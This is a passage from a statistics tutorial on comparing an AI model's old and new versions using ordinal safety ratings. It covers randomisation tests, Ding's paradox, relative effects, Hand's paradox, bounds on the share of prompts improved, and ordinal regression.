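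At a single cut, the worst case is easy to work out and needs no random tie-breaking. In the earlier experiment, the old version had ten clearly unsafe outputs out of 500 and the new version had none out of 500. To test whether at most three prompts moved out of "clearly unsafe", the developer supposes that the old version would have been clearly unsafe on three of the new version's prompts. The old version then has 10 of the 13 clearly unsafe outputs, and the p-value is just under 0.05, so the developer can conclude that at least four prompts improved. Supposing four instead of three gives a p-value of 0.09, so the test can't support a higher bound. Treating the arms separately gives at least three of the new version's prompts and at least five of the old version's, or eight in total. Given the old version's rate of 10 in 500, the real number across all 1,000 prompts is probably nearer 20.

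Caughey and colleagues apply their method to the effect of benzene on chromosomes, comparing 20 exposed people with 20 similar people who were not exposed. They conclude with 90 per cent confidence that benzene would damage the chromosomes of at least 15 of the 40. This assumes that exposure was random within the matched sample, an assumption that a randomised rating experiment doesn't need. When labels vary by chance, the number of prompts counted as improved includes some on which the new version got a better label only by chance.

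### The average null

A lower bound on improvements doesn't show whether they outweigh the deteriorations. To decide about release, the developer needs a hypothesis about all the units together. One such average null is that the relative effect equals one half, meaning that a random label from the new version is as likely to be better than a random label from the old version as it is to be worse. Any number of individual labels can change under this null, as long as these two probabilities are equal.

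The usual p-values of the rank-sum test don't control false rejections of the null hypothesis that the relative effect is one half, although the test seems natural for this hypothesis because it counts wins. Grendár argues that this is the test's real null hypothesis, and that textbooks are wrong to say that it tests whether two distributions are equal. This is right about what the test can detect in large samples.

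Suppose the new version always gets a C, while the old version gets an A ("clearly unsafe") on half the prompts and a D on the other half. The new version's outputs are rated safer than every A and less safe than every D, so the relative effect is one half. Switching versions changes every label, so the sharp null is false and a test of it should reject. But anyone who takes a rejection as evidence that one version is better overall would be wrong, and this error can occur far more than 5 per cent of the time.

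To calculate how often, suppose n of the N prompts go to the new version and m go to the old one, and let f = n/N. The estimated relative effect is the share of pairs that the new version wins. Every new-version label is a C, so this equals the share of As among the m old-version outputs.

If the N prompts are fixed, the draw picks m of them without replacement from a pool in which half would receive an A. In a large experiment, the variance of the share of As is about

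actual variance = f/(4m).

The test compares the result with a different variance, the one that shuffling produces. Shuffling treats the observed labels as fixed and mixes the new version's Cs with the old version's As and Ds. The pooled shares of the three labels are f, (1 − f)/2 and (1 − f)/2. Dividing the earlier tie-corrected variance of the rank sum by (nm)² gives, for a large experiment,

shuffled variance = [1 − f³ − (1 − f)³/4] / (12fm).

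The ratio of the actual variance to the shuffled one is therefore

3f² / [1 − f³ − (1 − f)³/4].

With four times as many prompts in the new arm, f is 0.8 and the ratio is 1.92/0.486, or 3.95. The square root of 3.95 is 1.99, so the estimate's actual standard deviation is about twice the one obtained by shuffling. A two-sided test at 0.05 rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 shuffled standard deviations from one half. That distance is only 0.99 actual standard deviations, so a normally distributed estimate centred on one half would be rejected 32 per cent of the time.

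If the prompts are fresh independent draws from a population, the number of As in the pool varies too. The actual variance is then 1/(4m), and the ratio has 3f in place of 3f². The results for several designs are:

| Prompts | Share in the new arm | Actual variance ÷ shuffled variance | False rejections of the average null |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 80% | 3.95 | 32% |
| fixed | 50% | 0.89 | 4% |
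| fixed | 20% | 0.14 | practically none |
| fresh draws | 50% | 1.78 | 14% |

The error rate in the first row is so high because most of the pooled labels are tied at C, so the result hardly varies from one shuffle to the next. The real result varies more because it depends on a small old arm in which every label is at one extreme or the other. A developer might well choose a small old arm to collect more data on the new version. Equal arms keep the error rate down for a fixed set of prompts, but not if the developer wants to generalise to the population the prompts came from.

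The problem doesn't arise when the test uses a single cut. Each label then reduces to yes or no, so the average null, that the same share of units reaches the cut under both versions, implies equal variances. Ding shows that the ordinary randomisation test is then valid for the average null in large samples, even with unequal arms. In the example, testing at the lowest cut would also be more useful, because the new version always reaches that cut and the old version reaches it only half the time.

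### Dividing by a standard error

The repair is to measure the relative effect in units of its own standard error, estimated separately from the two arms. For each new-version output, the developer calculates the share of old-version outputs that it beats, counting ties as half. For each old-version output, the developer calculates the share of new-version outputs that beat it. If these two sets of shares have variances v_new and v_old, and p is the estimated relative effect, the statistic is

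t = (p − ½) / √(v_new/n + v_old/m).

Brunner and Munzel proposed a statistic of this form in 2000. Dividing by an estimated standard error is called studentising. To use the statistic in a randomisation test, the developer recalculates both the relative effect and the standard error after every shuffle, because dividing by a standard error calculated only once would give the same p-value as not dividing at all.

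In the example, each new-version output beats the same share of old-version outputs, so v_new is zero. An old-version output loses to all the new ones if it is an A and to none if it is a D, so v_old is about ¼. The estimated variance is therefore 1/(4m). This is the exact variance for fresh draws, and the false-rejection rate falls from 14 per cent to 5 per cent. For fixed prompts the actual variance is f/(4m), so the estimate is too large and the test is conservative. It rejects about 3 per cent of the time when the new arm has four times as many prompts as the old arm, and 0.6 per cent of the time when the arms are the same size.

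This difference between fixed units and fresh draws is general. Chung and Romano (2013) studied studentised tests for independent samples, where the false-rejection rate approaches the chosen limit as the samples grow. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* deals with fixed units and averages of numerical outcomes, and proves that the rate ends up at or below the limit. The reason lies in a formula that Neyman published in 1923. The variance of the difference between the two arms' averages is

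S²_new/n + S²_old/m − S²_effect/N,

where the first two terms depend on the spread of the potential outcomes under each version, and the last on how much the effect varies from unit to unit. Nobody can estimate the last term directly, because nobody sees both potential outcomes of a unit. Leaving it out makes the standard error too large unless every unit has the same effect. The reasoning carries over to the relative effect, which in large samples behaves like a difference between two averages of the shares just described.

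The studentised test is exact for the sharp null with any number of units, since a randomisation test is valid with any statistic, but for the average null it controls false rejections only in large experiments. When the developer assigns whole raters to a version, they have to calculate the standard error from the raters' totals, and the experiment needs many raters, not just many ratings, to count as large.

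A one-sided test addresses the hypothesis that the new version is no better overall, meaning that the relative effect is at most one half. This is often the hypothesis a developer most wants to reject before a release. Unlike the no-improvement null, it can be true even if hundreds of prompts improved.

In a small experiment, some assignments can make every output from one version beat every output from the other. Both variances are then zero, and the formula divides by zero. The developer should decide in advance to count such an assignment as the most extreme possible result in its direction. In the eight-output example, the formula fails for the two of the 70 assignments that give the C and all three Ds to the same version.

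### Ding's paradox

If no label changes, the average can't change, so evidence against the average null should also be evidence against the sharp null. Yet Ding found that the usual test of the average null often rejects when Fisher's test of the sharp null does not.

In one simulation, Ding fixed the potential outcomes of 100 units, with a slightly higher average under treatment, and randomly assigned 50 units to each arm 1,000 times. Fisher's test, using the difference in averages, rejected the sharp null 497 times. Neyman's test, which compares the same difference with a standard error estimated from each arm, rejected the average null in all of those cases and in 15 more. In a second simulation, 70 units received a treatment that also doubled the spread of the outcomes, so the sharp null was again false. Fisher's test rejected it only 8 times in 1,000, while Neyman's test rejected the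 average null 70 times.

The two tests start from the same difference but divide it by different standard errors. Fisher's test pools all the outcomes as if the treatment had done nothing, so a real difference between the arms adds to the apparent random variation. If d is the true difference in averages, Fisher's variance exceeds Neyman's in large experiments by about

(1/m − 1/n)(S²_new − S²_old) + d²/N.

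The second term is never negative, so with arms of equal size Neyman's test is more powerful whenever the average effect is not zero. The first term can have either sign. It makes Fisher's test too cautious if the more variable arm is larger, as in the second simulation, and can make it reject the average null too often if that arm is smaller. Ding reports numerical examples in which the rank sum's shuffled results are also more spread out than its actual ones, but in the example with 80 per cent of prompts in the new arm, the shuffled results are less spread out.

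Ding also found the pattern in real experiments. Three Harvard students timed paper helicopters built with every combination of four design choices, flying each combination twice. Of the 15 effects, 7 were significant by Neyman's test and 2 by Fisher's. In a study with matched pairs and yes-or-no outcomes, 16 pairs favoured one side, 8 favoured the other and 62 tied. The one-sided p-value was 0.049 by Neyman's test and 0.076 by the exact version of Fisher's test, which here is the sign test.

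Most of the gap between the p-values in this last example comes from comparing an exact test with an approximate one, which makes the result less paradoxical. When Ding replaced Fisher's exact calculation with a bell-curve approximation, the p-value was 0.051, so the different standard errors account for only 0.002 of the gap. The helicopter result may have a similar weakness, since each estimate of spread is based on two flights.

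*Statistical Science* published Ding's paper in 2017 with a rejoinder and four discussion papers, including Bailey's defence of Fisher. If effects are constant, as Bailey says Fisher usually assumed, the paradox is only a difference in power between two tests of the same hypothesis, but that explanation doesn't work for ordered labels.

Another answer to the paradox is to studentise Fisher's test. Ding replies that this corrects the error rate in unequal arms, but the paradox also occurs in equal ones. With yes-or-no outcomes, studentising doesn't change the p-value, because every reasonable statistic ranks the assignments in the same order. Both points are correct, but a developer who uses the studentised randomisation test for both nulls gets only one p-value, so the two conclusions can't conflict. A conflict can arise only if the developer also runs Neyman's approximate test and compares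 the results.

Rejecting the average null without rejecting the sharp null is also logically consistent, because failing to reject the sharp null doesn't show that it is true. A developer who has validly rejected the average null may conclude that some label changed, whatever the result of Fisher's test.

In most safety comparisons with arms of equal size, Fisher's and Neyman's standard errors are nearly the same. If 87 per cent of 2,000 old-version outputs and 90 per cent of 2,000 new-version outputs reach a cut, Fisher's standard error is about 0.1 per cent larger than Neyman's. The difference can be much larger when the arms are unequal, so a developer should give both versions the same number of prompts unless there is a strong reason to favour one.

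## Stating the size of the change without a scale

A developer who has shown that the new version changed the labels still has to say by how much. Several summaries use only the order of the labels. They measure different things, so two summaries of the same ratings can rank the versions in opposite orders.

### The difference at each cut

The simplest summary is the gap between the two versions' shares at each cut. In the earlier experiment with 200 outputs from each version, where tests found both improvement and harm, the gaps are:

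| Cut | Old version | New version | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| borderline unsafe or better | 90% | 98% | +8 | 3 to 13 |
| borderline acceptable or better | 80% | 70% | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| fully acceptable | 20% | 20% | 0 | −8 to 8 |

Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference. With n new-version outputs and m old-version ones, the standard error is

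√[p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/m].

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each cut's interval separately. To have 95 per cent confidence in all three together, the developer can use 2.39 standard errors. The middle interval then runs from −20.3 to 0.3, which includes zero, so the developer can no longer be confident of a loss at that cut. A developer who cares mainly about one cut should name it in advance and keep the narrower interval.

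These differences are easy to connect to harm. A gain of 8 points at the lowest cut means 80 fewer clearly unsafe outputs per 1,000 prompts of the kind tested. If such prompts make up one in a thousand of all requests, and the intervention affects no others, that is 80 fewer per million requests. This fall from 10 to 2 per cent is also an 80 per cent reduction, but so is a fall from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The developer should therefore always report the shares beside the percentage.

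*Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) gives the example of an acute stroke trial in which 500 patients had outcomes in six ordered categories, from death to little or no disability. The treated group did better at every cut, by 1.1 percentage points for survival, 15.5 at a cut in the middle of the scale, and 5.6 for the best category. A single figure for the treatment's effect would not show that it barely changed the number of deaths.

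Volfovsky and colleagues think such differences carry little information when some are positive and others negative, unless a particular level has a meaning of its own. The levels of a safety scale do, so a safety team can act on a gain at one cut and a loss at another without combining them.

### The relative effect

A developer who wants one number without choosing scores can use the relative effect, the rank-sum test's count of wins turned into a proportion. Draw one output at random from each version, for separately chosen prompts. The relative effect is

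θ = P(new label is better) + ½ P(the labels are equal).

A value of 0.5 means the new output is better as often as it is worse. In the experiment above, the new output is better in 28.8 per cent of pairs, worse in 34.2 per cent and tied in 37 per cent. Counting each tie as half, the estimate is 0.288 + 0.185 = 0.473. The new version does slightly worse by this measure, although it produces a fifth as many clearly unsafe outputs.

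The standard error from the previous section, √(v_new/n + v_old/m), is 0.026 here, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.52. This interval includes one half, so the relative effect does not show which version does better overall. However, two of the three cuts show clear differences in opposite directions.

In a small experiment, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can produce nonsense. The eight-output example had 14.5 wins out of 16, for a relative effect of 0.91 with a standard error of 0.11. The interval would run from 0.69 to 1.12, and no probability can exceed 1. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a trial of pain relief after hip surgery, uses a common remedy. It calculates the interval for the log odds,

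ln[θ/(1 − θ)] ± 1.96 × SE/[θ(1 − θ)],

and converts the two ends back into probabilities. For the eight outputs, the result is 0.43 to 0.99. This interval includes one half, in agreement with the two-sided p-value of 0.086. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* reports that tests based on the log odds never exceeded their intended error rate in its simulations, though they were sometimes too cautious. The Brunner–Munzel test, which uses the relative effect itself, rejected too often in small samples.

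Part of the difficulty is that √(v_new/n + v_old/m) is only an approximation. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* gives the exact variance for independently drawn outputs:

[(m − 1)v_new + (n − 1)v_old + θ(1 − θ) − t/4] / (nm),

where t is the probability of a tie. With hundreds of outputs the last two terms hardly matter. Chiba (2017), in *Sharp nonparametric bounds and randomization inference for treatment effects*, takes another route and derives exact intervals from the random assignment.

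If the developer assigned each rater to a single version, the confidence interval has to reflect the number of raters. Lee and colleagues leave out one group at a time, recalculate the estimate, and use the variation among the results to calculate the interval. In their simulations with 100 groups whose size was related to the outcomes, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 91 to 93 per cent of the time when every pair of people had equal weight, and 94 to 95 per cent of the time when every pair of groups had equal weight.

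Medical trials often report the same comparison in other forms. The win ratio divides wins by losses and drops the ties. The win odds, θ/(1 − θ), count half the ties as wins and half as losses. The choice matters when most outputs are fully acceptable. Suppose the old version is clearly unsafe on 2 prompts in 100 and the new version on 1 in 100, with every other output fully acceptable. The new version wins 1.98 per cent of pairs and loses 0.98 per cent, so the win ratio is about 2, while the win odds are 1.02 and the relative effect is 0.505. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could conclude that the intervention doubled safety or that it did nothing.

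The relative effect also uses the rank sum's weights. In the two earlier experiments with 1,000 outputs, it is 0.5003 for the experiment with fewer severe failures and 0.539 for the one with better ordinary answers. It is therefore a poor measure of an intervention meant to reduce rare failures.

### Hand's paradox

The relative effect compares outputs for different prompts, so a value of 0.6 does not mean that 60 per cent of prompts improved. Finding that share requires comparing the two outputs for each prompt.

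Suppose there are only three prompts, and let A to D stand for the four labels from worst to best. The new version raises one prompt from B to C, raises another from C to D, and lowers the third from D to A. The relative effect compares each new label (C, D and A) with each old label (B, C and D), counting one point when the new label is better and half a point for a tie. C scores 1.5 points out of 3, D scores 2.5 and A scores 0, for a total of 4 out of 9. This is below one half, so the relative effect favours the old version, even though two of the three prompts improved with the new one.

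Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after a 1992 paper by David Hand. *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) lists published work that overlooks it. According to one textbook, a significant result gives physicians evidence that most of their patients will be better off with the treatment. A 2016 article presents the random-pair probability as the proportion of patients who get worse.

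Yu and colleagues also derive a formula for the gap between the two kinds of comparison, which is the share of prompts that do not get worse minus the share of random pairs in which the new label is at least as good. For every old label s and every new label t that is at least as good as s, the formula takes the share of prompts that go from s to t and subtracts the share that would do so if a prompt's two labels were unrelated. It then adds up these differences to get the gap. In the three-prompt example, the two shares that define the gap are 6/9 and 5/9.

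The two comparisons agree if the treatment adds the same amount to every unit, but a change between ordered labels has no defined amount. Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, prefer the same-patient comparison for trials in a fatal nerve disease because its meaning is clearer. That clarity is less of an advantage for a release decision, because the share of prompts that improved doesn't reflect the size of each change. In the three-prompt example, one prompt fell from fully acceptable to clearly unsafe, and the share counts that fall no more heavily than a rise of one label.

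The paradox cannot occur with two labels, because the share of prompts that improve minus the share that get worse equals the difference between the two versions' proportions of the better label, regardless of how the labels pair up. Each cut reduces the scale to two labels, so a developer who reports differences at cuts avoids the paradox.

### Three versions in a circle

Comparing more than two versions exposes another weakness of the relative effect. Suppose versions X, Y and Z receive these labels on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

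| Version | Labels |
|---|---|
| X | always 3 |
| Y | 2 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.4 |
| Z | 1 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.6 |

X beats Y whenever Y gets a 2, so its relative effect against Y is 0.60. Y beats Z whenever Y gets a 5, and also when Y gets a 2 and Z gets a 1, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Z beats X whenever Z gets a 4, which gives 0.60. A developer who replaced X with Z, then Z with Y, then Y with X would make an improvement each time and end up with the original version.

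*Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) explains that the circle is a property of the distributions, not of sampling error, so more ratings wouldn't resolve it. The circle also remains with four labels. If the top two are merged, Y's relative effect against Z falls to 0.52. On the running scale, X would then be borderline acceptable every time and would still lose to Z, which is clearly unsafe on 40 per cent of prompts.

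*Success-Odds* (2020) describes three dice with the same property and suggests comparing each one with a mixture of all three. Against an equal mixture of X, Y and Z, their relative effects are 0.500, 0.513 and 0.487, so Y ranks first and Z last. But the ranking depends on what else is in the mixture. If the developer adds a fourth version that behaves exactly like X, Y falls to 0.485 and Z rises to 0.515, which moves Z from last to first.

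*Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) points out that the share of prompts improved can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose that on three prompts version X receives the labels 1, 2 and 3, version Y receives 3, 1 and 2, and version Z receives 2, 3 and 1. X beats Y on two prompts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Mean scores cannot do this, because when each label has a fixed score, each version's mean is a single number. A developer who has to rank several versions therefore has good reason to choose scores based on harm, or to rank the versions at a single cut.

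### How many prompts improved

The share improved remains an attractive figure, because it seems to answer the question people actually ask. One label per prompt cannot reveal it. The experiment shows how common each label is under each version, but not which old label goes with which new one. For the experiment with cut differences of +8, −10 and 0, all three of these hidden patterns would produce the same label shares:

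| Old label → new label | Few changes | Many changes | Many small gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 2 | | |
| A → B | 8 | | 10 |
| A → C | | 10 | |
| B → B | 10 | | |
| B → C | | 10 | 10 |
| C → A | | 2 | |
| C → B | 10 | 28 | |
| C → C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| C → D | | 20 | 20 |
| D → A | | | 2 |
| D → B | | | 18 |
| D → C | | 20 | |
| D → D | 20 | | |
| **Improved, of 100** | **8** | **40** | **40** |
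| **Worse, of 100** | **10** | **50** | **20** |

The last pattern is Hand's paradox again, since twice as many prompts improve as get worse while the relative effect is 0.473.

The label shares do limit what is possible. Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, give exact limits. Let Δ_j be the new version's share at or above label j minus the old version's share there. Then

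- the share improved is at least the largest Δ_j, and at most 1 plus the smallest value of (Δ_j − new share of j);
- the share not made worse is at least the largest value of (old share of j + Δ_j), and at most 1 plus the smallest Δ_j.

In numbers per 100 prompts:

| Label j | Old | New | Δ_j | Old + Δ_j | Δ_j − new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clearly unsafe | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| B, borderline unsafe | 10 | 28 | 8 | 18 | −20 |
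| C, borderline acceptable | 60 | 50 | −10 | 50 | −60 |
| D, fully acceptable | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Between 8 and 40 prompts improved. Between 50 and 90 did not get worse, so between 10 and 50 got worse. At least 8 improved because 8 more prompts reach one of the cuts with the intervention than without it, so at least 8 must have crossed it upwards. At most 40 improved because an improved prompt must either end above C or start below it, and only 20 prompts end above C and only 20 start below it. Statisticians call such limits sharp when some hidden pattern reaches each of them, as the first two patterns in the earlier table do.

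*Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* (Lu, Zhang and Ding, 2019) derives separate limits for the difference between the share improved and the share made worse. In this example the difference lies between −30 and +20 points, so the label shares are not enough to tell even whether more prompts improved than got worse.

These limits assume the label shares are known. The lower bounds from randomisation tests also account for chance, so they are lower. Inserting the observed shares into the formulas makes the lower limit too high on average, because the limit is the largest of several noisy numbers, and the largest tends to be one that chance has inflated. In simulations by Lu and colleagues with 100 units, one such limit averaged 0.637 when the true value was 0.600. A correction based on resampling the data reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.010.

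Knowing the type of each prompt can narrow the range. For example, the developer calculates the limits separately for hostile and harmless prompts, then averages them, weighted by the number of prompts of each type.

A stronger assumption, that a prompt's two labels are unrelated, narrows the range to a single figure of 28.8 per cent improved, but it is hard to defend. Lu and colleagues suggest using the figure calculated this way as a lower limit when a unit's two labels are unlikely to be negatively related. Mandel and Rodan show that this limit can be far too high. If an intervention changes nothing and the four labels are equally common, the share improved is zero, but the limit is 37.5 per cent. In the stroke trial, the label shares alone put the share of patients who benefited between 15.5 and 79 per cent. Assuming independence would raise the lower limit to 48.6 per cent, while a weaker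 assumption that Mandel and Rodan find more plausible raises it only to 22.4 per cent.

If both versions answer every prompt and a different rater labels each answer, each prompt has a pair of labels, and the developer can count the prompts on which the new version got the better label. Some of that count comes from disagreement between raters. In the earlier A/A example, about 17 per cent of prompts would seem to improve and as many would seem to get worse, although nothing had changed.

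### What happens to the outputs that would have been clearly unsafe

A safety team may care more about the prompts the old version handles worst than about how many prompts improved. Volfovsky and colleagues intend their conditional summaries, such as the median new label among those prompts, mainly for planning later interventions. For example, a doctor might give an antidepressant only to people who would otherwise be sad, if their median outcome on the drug is "happy". Similarly, a developer could send only certain prompts to the new version.

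In the example, the old version would be clearly unsafe on 10 prompts in 100 and the new one on 2. The label shares therefore show that at least 8 of those 10 prompts would get a better label, but they don't show which label. Each of the other three labels applies to at least 20 of the new version's outputs, so all ten prompts could end up at B, all at C or all at D, and their median label could be any of the three.

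One way to learn more is to assume that the new version never makes a label worse. With two labels, this assumption determines the whole hidden pattern. With more than two, it only sets limits, such as that the median new label is no worse than the median old label. The assumption is false in this example, because fewer outputs reach "borderline acceptable" under the new version.

The other way is to model the relationship between a prompt's two labels. In a study of men's education, Volfovsky and colleagues estimated the median education men would have reached with a graduate parent, grouping the men by the education they would have reached without one. For men who would not have finished high school, the estimate depended on the assumed correlation between the two outcomes, but for men who would have stopped at a high school diploma, it was a bachelor's degree at all four correlations they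 tried. More data would not reveal the right correlation, because no one can observe both outcomes for the same man.

A developer can avoid these assumptions by asking instead what the new version does for prompts on which the old version has already failed. The developer runs the old version on a large set of prompts, keeps those on which it was clearly unsafe, and then runs a new randomised experiment on them with fresh outputs from both versions. The old version needs fresh outputs because, if it is clearly unsafe only half the time on each of these prompts, half of them will seem repaired on the second attempt even if the developer changes nothing. The differences at the cuts in the second experiment then measure the new version's effect on these prompts.

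### Ordinal regression

The main rival to these summaries is ordinal regression, which supposes that every output has a position on a hidden continuous scale. Thresholds divide the scale into intervals, and the interval an output falls into determines its label. A common form of the model is

ln[P(label at or above cut k) / P(label below cut k)] = a_k + b × (1 if new version) + rater effect + prompt effect.

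Each a_k reflects the position of one threshold. The number b is the effect of the new version, and e^b is an odds ratio. Strict raters and prompts that tend to draw unsafe answers have negative effects. The developer usually treats the rater and prompt effects as random draws whose spread the model estimates.

This helps most when raters don't all rate the same items. In Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions. Each expert rated only some of the sessions, so a session's raw average depended partly on who had rated it. The models included a separate level for each rater and each session. The main analysis treated the 1-to-5 ratings as numbers and used an ordinal model only as a check.

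A rater effect that is a single number per rater shifts all of that rater's labels up or down together. This fits a rater who is consistently strict, but not one like the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response the same score and whose thresholds were unusually far apart.

A more serious assumption is that b is the same at every cut (proportional odds). If the old version reaches the three cuts 90, 80 and 20 per cent of the time and the odds ratio is 2, the new version must reach them 95, 89 and 33 per cent of the time. In the model, one version therefore always does better than the other at every cut, whatever the data look like. In the experiment with cut differences of +8, −10 and 0, the separate odds ratios are 5.4, 0.58 and 1. A model without rater or prompt effects would replace them with a single value slightly below 1, which would hide the large improvement at the unsafe end.

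The same thing can happen even when one treatment dominates. The original analysis of the stroke trial reported an adjusted odds ratio of 1.67. The unadjusted odds ratios for each cut, calculated from the counts that Mandel and Rodan give, are 1.07 for survival and then 1.43, 1.89, 2.05 and 2.06. The developer can solve this problem by giving each cut its own b, but the result is again one effect per cut.

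The overall odds ratio also need not be an average of the odds ratios for separate groups of prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of old-version outputs acceptable, and half are hard, with 10 per cent acceptable. If the odds ratio is 3 in each half, these shares rise to 96.4 and 25 per cent. The overall share rises from 50 to 60.7 per cent, which is an odds ratio of 1.5. Adding prompt effects to the model can therefore change the odds ratio a great deal, even with perfect randomisation. The percentage-point differences in the two halves, 6.4 and 15, do average to the overall difference of 10.7.

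The hidden scale has no natural unit. Volfovsky and colleagues point out that multiplying all positions and thresholds by five leaves every label unchanged but makes the average effect five times as large. Software sets the unit by fixing the spread of the random error. One common version of the model sets the error's standard deviation to 1 and another to about 1.8, so the same ratings give a noticeably larger b in the second. An effect of 0.4 on the hidden scale therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, because the size of the unit depends on the software's settings.

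In the Bayesian form of the model, the developer begins with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the ratings. In the procedure of Volfovsky and colleagues, the computer repeats a cycle thousands of times. It draws a hidden position consistent with each output's label, then draws the version's effect and the thresholds, then fills in the missing potential labels and calculates whatever summary the developer wants. The spread of these summaries shows the uncertainty. Because the thresholds have no standard starting distribution, Volfovsky and colleagues prefer a variant that omits the thresholds and requires only that outputs with better labels have higher hidden positions. Neither variant can estimate from the ratings how a unit's two potential labels are related.

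Ordinal regression is best used to produce a summary that has a meaning outside the model. The developer can predict each prompt's label probabilities under both versions, average them for each version, and report the difference between versions at each cut between labels. Sani, Blette and colleagues (2026) use a model of this family to estimate the relative effect in *Semiparametric Outcome Regression-Based Estimator of Mann-Whitney-type Causal Effect*. Their model depends only on ranks, so recoding the outcomes without changing their order doesn't change the estimate.

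### Matching the summary to the decision

For a release decision, the differences at the cuts should come first, because the harm depends on how many outputs of each kind reach users. Other decisions call for other summaries:

| Decision | Summary | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release the version with fewer severe failures | Difference at the lowest cut | Missing losses higher up the scale |
| Accept some losses in return for gains | Cut differences weighted by harm | Readers may weigh the harms differently |
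| Say which of two versions tends to get better labels | Relative effect | Rare failures hardly affect it |
| Rank three or more versions | One cut, or scores based on harm | The relative effect can run in a circle |
| Judge how many prompts improved or got worse | Limits on each share | The range may be too wide to be useful |
| Use the new version only where the old one fails | Cut differences in a new experiment on past failures | Mistaking chance recoveries for repairs |
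| Compare versions when raters have uneven workloads | Ordinal regression, converted to cut differences | One effect may not fit every cut |
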